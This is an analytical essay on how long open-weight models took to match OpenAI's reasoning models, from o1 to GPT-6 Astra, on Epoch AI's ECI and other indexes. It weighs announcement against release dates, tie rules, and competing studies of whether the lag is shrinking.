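People were already suspicious of the December figure. OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath, as Fortune (2025) reported in January, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to most of them. Epoch AI was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI had run the December test itself, on problems it owned, with a model nobody else could try, although none of this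 shows that it trained o3 on the answers.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests more ordinary explanations for the gap between 25% and 10%. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its attempts) or more computation. The problem sets also differed, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in the later one Epoch AI used. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could not say which of these mattered most.

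OpenAI had given some warning. In the December video Mark Chen, its head of research, said that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". According to a TechCrunch report that Business Ghana republished as *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the results OpenAI published that month also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's later result. Most people remembered only the higher score. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in April that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in practice, which might change its benchmark results.

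OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that the model, at high effort and with a tool for running Python code, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, compared with 25% for o3-preview, a much larger model. In Epoch AI's ranking that April, however, o3-mini came between o4-mini and o3, which puts its score between 10% and 19%, even though Epoch AI also let models run Python. No one has reported that OpenAI tested a separate preview version of o3-mini with a bigger budget, yet its score was at least 13 points lower in Epoch AI's test. Much of the drop for o3 therefore probably also came from the test conditions, and the change of model explains only part of it.

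Newer FrontierMath scores can't show whether the released o3 was better than o3-preview. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed faulty problems after finding errors in 42% of the whole set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It had also raised the number of tokens a model may use tenfold, to a million. The released o3 now scores 33%, and Epoch AI's *o4-mini* gives o4-mini 36%. The 33% isn't comparable with o3-preview's original 25%, because nobody has run o3-preview on the corrected problems, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the corrections raised scores across the board.

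*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay written after o3-mini came out, argues that many of the problems these models solved needed surprisingly few ideas. Readers who cannot see the problems cannot tell whether a higher score means that a model can do deeper mathematics or only that it solved more of the easy problems.

### Where o3-mini fits

OpenAI released o3-mini 42 days after the December announcement and 11 days after R1. It was the first model of the o3 generation that people, including free users, could use, so its release date might seem like a compromise.

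o3-mini was roughly as capable as o1, not o3. Epoch AI's *o3-mini* puts both o3-mini and o1 at 141 on the ECI. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-mini scores 35% and o1 scores 31%. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 2073 on Codeforces and 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, far below o3-preview's 2727 and 71.7%. For most purposes, o3-mini was a faster and cheaper o1. That improvement partly supports those who said in January that OpenAI was about to move on, but it does not establish when OpenAI reached o3's level.

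### Which date to use

Counting from o3's announcement in December 2024 instead of its release in April 2025 adds 117 days, almost four months, to any follower's lag. A team that matched the released model 100 days after it came out would have a lag of 100 days counted from the release, or 217 days counted from the announcement. For comparison, Epoch AI's headline estimate of the whole lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier in early 2026 was four months.

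The argument for counting from the December announcement is that OpenAI clearly had the ability by then. ARC Prize had checked part of the evidence, and o3-preview did at least as well as the o3 that OpenAI later sold on every test above where both have scores under comparable rules. A company can also use a model in its own research long before selling it. For someone worried about what a leading company can do in private, even 20 December is too late, because OpenAI must have trained the model before showing it. The announcement also helped rivals by showing them that much higher scores were possible.

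The obvious objection to counting the December preview as a lead is that nobody could buy it. Outsiders could not run o3-preview on their own tests, so it has no ECI score and never will. They also could not see its costs in normal use or find its weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concluded that results from unpublished models need caution. A company under pressure can also announce early. Altman expected to release the full o3 shortly after the end of January, but OpenAI did not release it until mid-April. Counting from the announcement therefore credits OpenAI with two and a half months of delay, and would give it the same lead even if it had never released o3.

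Counting from the announcement also overstates OpenAI's lead, because it dates o3 from a demonstration but dates followers' models from their release. Followers had working versions before release too, and DeepSeek must have had R1 for at least a little while before 20 January. If private systems count, and the rumour that Google and Anthropic had unreleased models as good as o3 was true, then OpenAI had no lead over them.

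The release date is better for measuring lags because it compares models that people could use. Epoch AI also uses it, so a lag counted from 16 April 2025 can be compared with the estimates for other models. The announcement date is useful as a second figure because it shows how early OpenAI could reach that level, regardless of price. Using the announcement date doesn't make the December scores the level to match, so a follower that equals the released o3 may still be well short of o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1.

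The choice also changes the answer to the argument of January 2025. OpenAI had already moved on when R1 appeared if o3 is dated from its announcement, but not if it is dated from its release, since customers waited another 86 days for it. Using release dates also leaves a short gap in OpenAI's lead, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on the ECI before o3 came out. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro was released on 31 March and held first place for 16 days, until o3 overtook it.

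o1 and o3 have to be dated by the same rule, either announcement or release. R1 came 130 days after OpenAI published scores for the full o1, but only 46 days after it released the model. Compared with using release dates for both, dating only o3 by its announcement would add 117 days to the o3 lag and nothing to the o1 lag. Someone who did this could easily report that OpenAI's lead was growing because they had dated the two models differently.

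## When open models matched o1, o3 and o4-mini

Open-weight models took 130 days to match o1-preview, 232 days to match o1, and 286 days to match o3 and o4-mini, where a match means scoring at least as high on the May 2026 edition of the ECI. Each time, OpenAI had already released a better model. The lags run from the release of OpenAI's model to the release of the open-weight model that matched it. A small change in a score or a looser standard for a match can shift some of them by months.

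### The scores

These are the scores that Epoch AI gave OpenAI's reasoning models and the main open ones up to January 2026:

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 135.97 | 132.9–143.1 |
| 5 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.83 | 139.8–148.7 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | R1 (open) | DeepSeek | 139.86 | 137.4–145.2 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.27 | 144.2–154.3 |
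| 16 Apr 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI | 146.91 | 143.7–153.6 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 (open) | DeepSeek | 142.19 | 139.2–148.2 |
| 25 Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 (open) | Alibaba | 145.81 | 142.3–153.0 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (open) | OpenAI | 140.79 | 135.3–148.0 |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | Moonshot AI | 145.60 | 142.4–152.1 |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | DeepSeek | 146.46 | 143.3–152.5 |
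| 27 Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (open) | Moonshot AI | 148.22 | 145.1–154.6 |

R1-0528 is the updated R1 of May 2025. The long name of Alibaba's model is usually shortened to Qwen3-Thinking below.

R1 was the first open model to reach o1-preview's level, scoring almost 4 points higher. The best open model before it, DeepSeek's V3, scored 2.8 points below o1-preview.

o1 took longer. R1-0528 came within 0.64 points of it after 174 days, but Qwen3-Thinking was the first to pass it, 58 days later. The near miss doesn't seem to be an accident of one edition, since R1-0528 was also slightly behind o1 in the October 2025 edition from Epoch AI (by 0.93 points) and in the September 2026 edition (by 0.70). The 232 days run from o1's release in ChatGPT. Counting from 17 December 2024, the date of the version that Epoch AI tested, gives 220 days. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI first published scores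 for the full o1, gives 316.

Open models came close to o3 fairly quickly and then stalled. Qwen3-Thinking was 1.5 points behind o3 100 days after o3's release, but it took another 186 days for any open model to make up the difference. Interconnects called the open frontier of 2025 "brutally competitive", and new models did keep arriving. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 followed in December. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than Qwen3-Thinking, so the top open score rose by only 0.65 points in five months.

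Kimi K2.5 passed both o3 and o4-mini on 27 January 2026. That was 286 days after o3's release in April 2025 and 403 days after its announcement in December 2024.

The o4-mini figure is the least certain of the four. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed o4-mini by 0.45 points in the May edition, but leads it by 0.07 points (146.47 to 146.40) in Epoch AI's September edition. This change moves the match to 1 December 2025 and cuts the lag from 286 days to 229. The other three match dates are the same in both editions.

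Several open models had too few test results for a score, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek released on the same day as V3.2. Any of these could have matched an OpenAI model earlier than the table suggests, so leaving them out may have made the strict lag figures too long but can't have made them too short. QwQ-32B-Preview came out 77 days after o1-preview. If V3.2-Speciale had scored at least 0.8 points higher than V3.2, it would have matched o3, 57 days before Kimi K2.5 did.

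The lags for o1-preview, o1 and o3 average 216 days, or about seven months. Epoch AI found the same average lag for Chinese models behind American ones since 2023. The agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence, because both figures come from the same index and all three open models that matched OpenAI's are Chinese.

### What OpenAI had released by then

For a moving lead, it matters whether OpenAI had released its next model before an open one matched the last. It had done so each time:

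| OpenAI model | First matched by | Lag | OpenAI's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | R1 | 130 days | o1, 46 days before the match |
| o1 | Qwen3-Thinking | 232 days | o3, 100 days before the match |
| o3 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 days | GPT-5, 173 days before the match |

OpenAI also released o3-pro between o3 and GPT-5, but Kimi K2.5 matched that too, by 0.09 points.

The last column also gives each open model's lag at release, because OpenAI's next model was its first to score higher than the open model. R1 was 46 days behind OpenAI at release, R1-0528 was 174, Qwen3-Thinking 100, DeepSeek-V3.2 229 and Kimi K2.5 173. None of the later models was as close as R1, so anyone who expected in January 2025 that followers would stay that close was wrong about the following year.

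On the ECI, R1 matched o1-preview but was 3 points below o1, which OpenAI had already been selling for almost seven weeks. OpenAI was therefore ahead of R1 even without o3, which nobody could use yet. In January 2025, both sides of the argument mostly assumed that R1 had reached o1's level, so the reply that OpenAI had moved on seemed to depend on o3.

This lead was only over open models. According to Epoch AI, o1 held first place on the ECI for a little over three months, the longest run since GPT-4's year in first place. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, then overtook it almost four months before an open model matched o1.

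### How much a tie shortens the lags

Most of the models in the table have overlapping intervals, so a rule that counts ties as matches gives much shorter lags. But the intervals in the May edition exaggerate how uncertain the order is. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 by definition, yet the May edition gives it an interval from 146.4 to 157.6. That width probably comes from uncertainty about the whole scale, which moves all the models up or down together and has little effect on their order.

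The September edition gives no interval for GPT-5, and its intervals for the other models are much narrower than in May. The interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, less than a third as wide as before. R1's runs from 137.3 to 140.8, so the two no longer overlap.

Anyone can apply a rough tie rule to both editions by counting a follower as tied if the top of its interval reaches the leader's score. The follower's estimate goes above the top of its 90% interval in only 5% of Epoch AI's resampled fits, so this is close to the organisation's own 5% standard. It is slightly harder on the follower, because it ignores the uncertainty in the leader's score. It gives these lags, in days:

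| OpenAI model | Strict, May | Strict, September | Tie, May | Tie, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 130 | 130 | 105 | 130 |
| o1 | 232 | 232 | 46 | 174 |
| o3 | 286 | 286 | 42 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 286 | 229 | 42 | 100 |

With the May intervals, R1-0528 ties with o3 only 42 days after o3's release. That is hard to believe, because R1-0528 scored 5 points lower than o3 and slightly lower than o1. With the same intervals, V3 also ties with o1-preview, although V3 was not a reasoning model.

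The September intervals give more plausible matches. R1-0528 ties with o1, which it trailed by less than a point, and Qwen3-Thinking ties with o3 and o4-mini. V3 now falls short of o1-preview, but by less than 0.2 points, so a 105-day lag between the two is still possible.

Allowing ties therefore shortens the lag by about two months for o1 and six months for o3. It also removes the apparent growth in OpenAI's lead. The strict lags are 130, 232 and 286 days, but with the September ties they are 130, 174 and 100. Open models got near o3 faster than they got near o1, then took much longer to gain the last point or two. Three lags are too few to show whether the lead was growing.

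### How close open models came on single tests

A few weeks after o3's release, reports on individual tests already made it seem that open models had nearly caught up. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, and *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that it approached the performance of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on DeepSeek's own tests. R1-0528 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and on LiveCodeBench, but trailed it on GPQA Diamond, Aider and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. It trailed o3 on all six.

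So even by DeepSeek's account, R1-0528 had not matched o3 on any of these tests, though it was a large improvement on the first R1. Its score rose from 53.3% to 71.6% on Aider, well above the 61.7% that DeepSeek had listed for o1 in January, and from 8.5% to 17.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek kept V3 as the base model and gave it more of the kind of training that had produced R1. The new version also used nearly twice as many tokens on the 2025 AIME, so part of the gain came from longer reasoning.

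R1-0528 scores 5.1 points below o3 on the ECI, which is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year. The word "approaches" can describe the individual results fairly but still misrepresent how far apart the models are in time, especially on tests where both score near the top.

Open models compare best with OpenAI's on contest mathematics. DeepSeek also trained a small model from Alibaba, with 8 billion parameters, on R1-0528's reasoning. It scored 76.3% on the 2025 AIME, against 76.7% for o3-mini at medium effort. So 117 days after o3-mini's release, a model that a hobbyist could run at home on a single graphics processor had nearly matched it on that one test. According to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, though, the small model did less well on LiveCodeBench, and on GPQA it scored below all the other models DeepSeek reported.

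An open model had passed the released o3 on GPQA by 22 December 2025, 250 days after o3's release and not much sooner than the strict match on the ECI. AI Stats, an unofficial collection of published scores, lists GLM-4.7 at 85.7%, compared with the 82% that Epoch AI measured for o3. The two scores may come from different test conditions, and GLM-4.7 was still behind the 87.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3-preview. GLM-4.7 was also 2.7 points below the released o3 on the ECI, so it had passed o3 on graduate-level science questions but not in general.

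Some apparent matches are much less reliable. AI Stats lists Kimi K2 Thinking at 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, almost level with the 51.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released three months later. But the Kimi score is marked as inferred from a similarly named entry, and Gemini had search and code tools during the test. The ECI puts Gemini 3.1 Pro 11 points ahead.

People's preferences can also suggest a match that the ECI doesn't show. In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, the investor Tunguz (2026) counted GLM-4.6 among the open models that had caught up with closed ones, based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Z.ai released GLM-4.6 at the end of September 2025. Its ECI score of 141.38 is below o1's, although the interval around it is 14 points wide. Perhaps voters saw little difference because most of their questions were too easy to reveal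 one.

### When an open model reached o3-preview's ARC-AGI-1 score

On ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, o3-preview had scored 75.7% in its cheaper run and 87.5% in its expensive one. An open model had passed both scores by 16 July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* records a score of 94.5% on that date for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Tunguz counts as an open-weight model.

That was 573 days after OpenAI announced o3. This is an upper limit, because the list begins in June 2026 and an earlier open model may have passed one or both scores. If none did, this was the longest lag of any o3 result discussed here, twice the 286 days for the released o3 on the ECI and 170 days longer than the 403 days from the announcement.

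The wait was long partly because of what OpenAI chose to show. Even OpenAI's o3-pro fell far short of both scores, and an open-model developer had little reason to spend thousands of dollars per puzzle to match a demonstration. Kimi K3 was also 10 points ahead of the released o3 on the September ECI, so open models did not need to match the ARC score to catch up with the o3 that people could buy.

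### OpenAI's own open model

In August 2025, 111 days after releasing o4-mini, OpenAI released an open-weight reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, and described it as close to o4-mini on the main reasoning tests. If it had matched o4-mini, the lag between a closed OpenAI model and an open equivalent would have been less than four months instead of nine.

The ECI doesn't support that. It puts gpt-oss-120b at 140.79, which is 6.1 points below o4-mini and within a point of o3-mini. The interval for gpt-oss-120b is wide, but in the September edition it doesn't overlap with o4-mini's, since it ends at 143.5 and o4-mini's begins at 144.2. OpenAI may still have been right about the tests it chose, just as R1 had matched o1 on some tests but not on others.

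Even a perfect match by gpt-oss-120b would still have been little evidence of how quickly other teams can catch up, because OpenAI built the model itself. Publishing its weights shows what OpenAI is willing to give away. For a company that wants the best model it can run on its own machines, though, gpt-oss-120b should count like any other open model.

The choice doesn't affect any lag in this section. Qwen3-Thinking came out 11 days before gpt-oss-120b and scored 5 points higher, so OpenAI's model never held the open record. Its release could still have helped replicators later, because anyone could then study a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained.

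### Did R1 already match o3 at equal cost?

All these comparisons use each model's best score, regardless of what the answers cost. Another argument, from early 2025, was that R1 might already have been as good as o3 if both had the same budget per answer.

A reasoning model's accuracy depends on how much computation it uses for an answer, so a curve of accuracy against computation describes its performance better than a single score. OpenAI's December results for o3 used so much computation that each answer was very expensive, while R1's answers were much cheaper. R1 did about as well as o3-mini at medium effort. It scored higher on Codeforces (2029 to 1997) and the 2024 AIME (79.8% to 78.2%), but lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% to 74.9%). DeepSeek charged about a sixth as much for R1 as OpenAI did for o1-mini, and about a thirtieth as much as OpenAI did for o1. If R1's price reflected what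 it cost to run, o3 might have done no better on the same budget.

The weakest step is treating price as cost. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If the cost of a token rises roughly in line with that number, the prices would imply about 220 billion active parameters for o1-mini and 1.1 trillion for o1. OpenAI has not published either figure, but both seem too high, especially for o1-mini, which was sold as a small model. More likely, OpenAI charged a much larger margin. R1 was probably cheaper to run, but by less than the prices suggest. The cost of solving a problem also depends on how many tokens each model needs, so a cheaper model that uses twice as many loses half its advantage.

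The argument also relies on o3-mini as a stand-in for o3. The two may have had different curves, and nobody outside OpenAI could check in January 2025 by running o3 at a low budget. These numbers make it plausible that R1 matched o3-mini at a similar or lower cost, but the claim that it matched o3 itself is a guess.

Even if the guess is right, R1 would have matched o3 only at the cheap end of o3's curve. That is enough for someone with thousands of routine questions, who would not pay for long thinking anyway, so OpenAI may have had no useful lead for that person in January 2025. It doesn't help someone with one very hard problem and plenty of money, who needs a model that keeps improving as they spend more.

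## Whether GPT-5 and later releases kept the lead, and whose lead it was

From GPT-5's release until at least the start of September 2026, OpenAI always had a model on sale that scored higher on the ECI than any open-weight one. Its lead over other companies with closed models was much shorter. OpenAI lost first place to Google twice in 2025 and to Anthropic in June 2026. In October 2026 Moonshot AI presented a model that scored above OpenAI's best on a different index, and whose weights were to be released later.

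### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

GPT-5 had been out for 173 days when Kimi K2.5 matched o3 in January 2026, and no open model matched GPT-5 until April. In the May 2026 edition of the ECI, the first to do so was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, 256 days after GPT-5. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released 13 days before Kimi K2.6, scored 0.06 points below GPT-5 in that edition. In the September edition, GLM-5.1 scored 0.85 points above GPT-5, which reduces the lag to 243 days.

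The September edition is also the newest full table from Epoch AI, and the only one with both GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 in it. It gives these lags for OpenAI's main releases, leaving out GPT-5.3 Codex and the more expensive Pro versions:

| OpenAI model | Released | ECI | First open model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | GLM-5.1 (150.85) | 243 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.31 | Kimi K3 (157.33) | 228 days |
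| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 156.49 | Kimi K3 (157.33) | 144 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 158.67 | none by 1 Sep 2026 | over 131 days |

Kimi K3 has two possible release dates. Moonshot offered it through its own service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Nobody else could run the model until the weights were out, so the table measures both of its lags to 27 July. Using 16 July would shorten both lags by 11 days.

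DeepSeek did less well in this period than its reputation might suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5, and scored 149.24, slightly below GPT-5's score. DeepSeek's updates of 31 July and 13 August both passed GPT-5.2, but Kimi K3 had passed it a few days before the first update. Before Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had come closest, falling 1.3 points short of GPT-5.2 in June.

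o1-preview, o1 and o3 had stayed unmatched for 130, 232 and 286 days. Adding 243, 228 and 144 makes it look as if OpenAI's lead grew until o3 and has shrunk ever since. But the last two figures come from a single event. Kimi K3 scored 5.3 points more than GLM-5.2, about four and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual rate, and so it passed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same day. GPT-5.4 has the shorter lag only because OpenAI released it 84 days later. If Kimi K3 had scored one point less, GPT-5.4 would still have been unmatched in September's data, and if it had scored 1.4 points more, GPT-5.5 would have had a lag of just 95 days.

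The tie rule, which greatly shortened o3's lag, has less effect here. GPT-5's lag stays at 243 days because no earlier open model had an interval that reached 150. GPT-5.2's lag falls to 187 days, with GLM-5.2 counted as its match. GPT-5.5's lag is 95 days because Kimi K3 ties with it.

By the time an open model matched each of these, OpenAI had released a newer one. GPT-5.2 had been out for 117 days when GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5. When Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.4, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of OpenAI's lead varied. Its best model was 3.0 points ahead of R1 on the day R1 came out, 6.9 ahead of Kimi K2.5, 7.7 ahead of GLM-5.1 and 4.4 ahead of Kimi K3.

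Kimi K3 cost nearly as much to run as GPT-5.6 Sol, at $0.94 per task against $1.04 on Artificial Analysis's index (2026). R1, by contrast, had been a bargain version of an older OpenAI model, which DeepSeek sold at about a thirtieth of o1's price. Someone who wanted a cheap open model in July 2026 had to accept one that was further behind, such as GLM-5.2, which cost $0.32 per task.

### GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro

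OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is too new for the September edition. OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it reached 169 on the ECI, a record until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

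The best available comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro is the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* gives OpenAI's model 53 and Moonshot's 44. OpenAI held that comfortable lead over Moonshot until 23 October 2026, when Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the new model scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

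GPT-6 Astra does not appear in Epoch AI's data of 1 September, so OpenAI probably released it in September or October. In that case an open model matched it within about two months, less than half the 130 days it took one to match o1-preview. With every earlier model, OpenAI had released a better one before an open model caught up. That order may have changed this time, because Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored everything OpenAI was selling. OpenAI had a stronger model by mid-November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two models at the top of the ECI. This short delay is only just compatible with a moving lead.

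Two points on one index are weak evidence, and the ECI may show a different result. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score of 169 is almost 12 points above Kimi K3's in the September edition. To match it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed about nine months of normal progress in little more than three months, even allowing for a point or two of drift between editions. It did make a jump of that kind on the Intelligence Index, from 44 to 55, but a test of general ability with different benchmarks might show a smaller one.

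### Whether the lag was shrinking

Two studies from the second half of 2026 seem to show the lag falling by half or more, though they measured different things.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated lags at release. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, because the company changes the tests in its main index from one version to the next. He dated each open model from the day its weights became public and compared it with closed models from any company:

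| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release | First closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 Nov 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 Dec 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka named the two Claude models. The other two follow from the dates, since OpenAI released o1-preview 130 days before R1's weights came out and GPT-5.5 95 days before 27 July. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a running lag of 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that day with 368 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, had 337 and Ergo, the best American one, had 323. Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

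The lag fell from 130 days for R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But R1 and Kimi K3 came out 18 months apart, and for most of that time the lag on the ECI was longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 229 days behind OpenAI when it came out in December 2025, GLM-5.1 was 117 days behind in April, and GLM-5.2 was 187 days behind in June. So the lag grew during 2025 and then came down again, which a comparison of only R1 and the two Kimi models would not show.

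The starting point is also uncertain. R1 lagged by 130 days on Raschka's index, because o1-preview scored at least as high there, but by only 46 days on the ECI, where R1 beat o1-preview. The two indexes agree much better about Kimi K3. On the ECI, the first closed model to score above it was GPT-5.4 Pro, 144 days earlier, or GPT-5.5, 95 days earlier, if we leave out the expensive Pro versions. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index but more than six months behind OpenAI on the ECI.

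At the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, did not use one scale for the whole period. They argued that every test belongs to its time, because developers train for it until all the good models score close to the maximum. They therefore divided the history of language models into three eras and chose new tests for each. For every era they set the best result to 100, scored the other models relative to it and averaged the tests. Then they measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of the era:

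- In the era of early scaling, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Meta's Llama-2-70B managed only 39.9 in July 2023, and no open model closed the gap until Llama-3.1-405B scored 86 a year later. That was almost 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo went on sale.
- In the reasoning era, R1 came within 12.1 points of o1, and R1-0528 closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
- In the current era, of models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

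Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the time to catch up halves with each generation, but they had data from only three eras, and the third figure depends on which model is counted as the first. They wrote that most experts date the agentic era from Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and did better on their own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is less than a third shorter than the previous era's 8.5 months.

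The second figure may also be too high, because the 8.5 months are counted from the release of o1-preview in September 2024. If the model in the comparison was the full o1, which went on sale 12 weeks later, R1-0528 took 5.7 months to catch up, and the third era is hardly faster than the second.

We can also use the ECI to time the same races. R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days, and GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 134. For the first era, Epoch AI's table puts Llama-2-70B slightly above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (113.6 to 113.0). If the original version was no better than the June one, that match took 139 days. On this scale, the time to catch up barely changed across the three eras. Scores from 2023 are very uncertain, and Llama-2-70B's tie with GPT-3.5 Turbo will surprise many people who used both. Still, the trend in catch-up times isn't very solid if it disappears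 when we change the tests.

Even if the catch-up time truly halved, that would be little evidence about a moving lead, because it is measured against the first model of an era, which is a fixed target. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on 20 April 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 followed three days later. Followers were taking less time to match a given model, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also releasing leading models more often. Cloutier and colleagues found that the two companies together released one every 51 days in this era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that.

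When Kimi K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap between the best Chinese and American models had closed from six to eight months to "something approaching a matter of weeks". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted him and reported that Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. That ranking fits his claim, because Claude Fable 5 was five weeks old and no earlier model ranked above Kimi K3, which implies a gap of about five weeks. Raschka later calculated a gap of almost 14 weeks, using the index meant for comparisons over time.

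Moonshot AI itself conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3*, that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". It published results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 19 on which Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Developers choose which results to publish, so 19 wins out of 35 probably overstates Kimi K3's performance against GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ECI, Kimi K3 is 3.7 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. *On Kimi K3*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter, notes that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put the model exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. On that view, Moonshot built a bigger model and got about the performance one would expect from it.

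Cloutier and colleagues had similar doubts about their own result. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they kept using Claude Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it and partly because developers can train for public benchmarks.

The lag seems most likely to have grown during 2025, peaked around the turn of the year and shortened by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026 is in the middle of the range of lags. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is the shortest in Raschka's published figures, but Ergo, released four weeks later, was almost six months behind. A single strong release can halve the lag temporarily, so it would take several in a row to show that followers have sped up.

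### OpenAI's lead over Google, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI also had rivals that kept their weights private, and they caught up much sooner. These are the first matches of each kind on the September edition, with lags in days:

| OpenAI model | First closed rival | Lag | First open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 131 | R1 | 130 |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 116 | Qwen3-Thinking | 232 |
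| o3 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 | Kimi K3 | 228 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 | Kimi K3 | 144 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 | none by 1 Sep 2026 | over 131 |

The first row helps explain the shock of January 2025. R1 matched o1-preview one day before Google did, so an open model was the first of any kind to catch up. No open model was the first to catch up again. For the five models from o1 to GPT-5.4, closed rivals took an average of 115 days to catch up, and open models took 227.

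o3's lag over closed rivals is the least secure. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 84 days after o3. In the September edition it falls 0.15 points short of o3, but in the May edition from Epoch AI it is 0.16 points ahead. By the older figures, then, xAI matched o3 in less than three months. It did not take first place in either edition, because OpenAI had released o3-pro by then.

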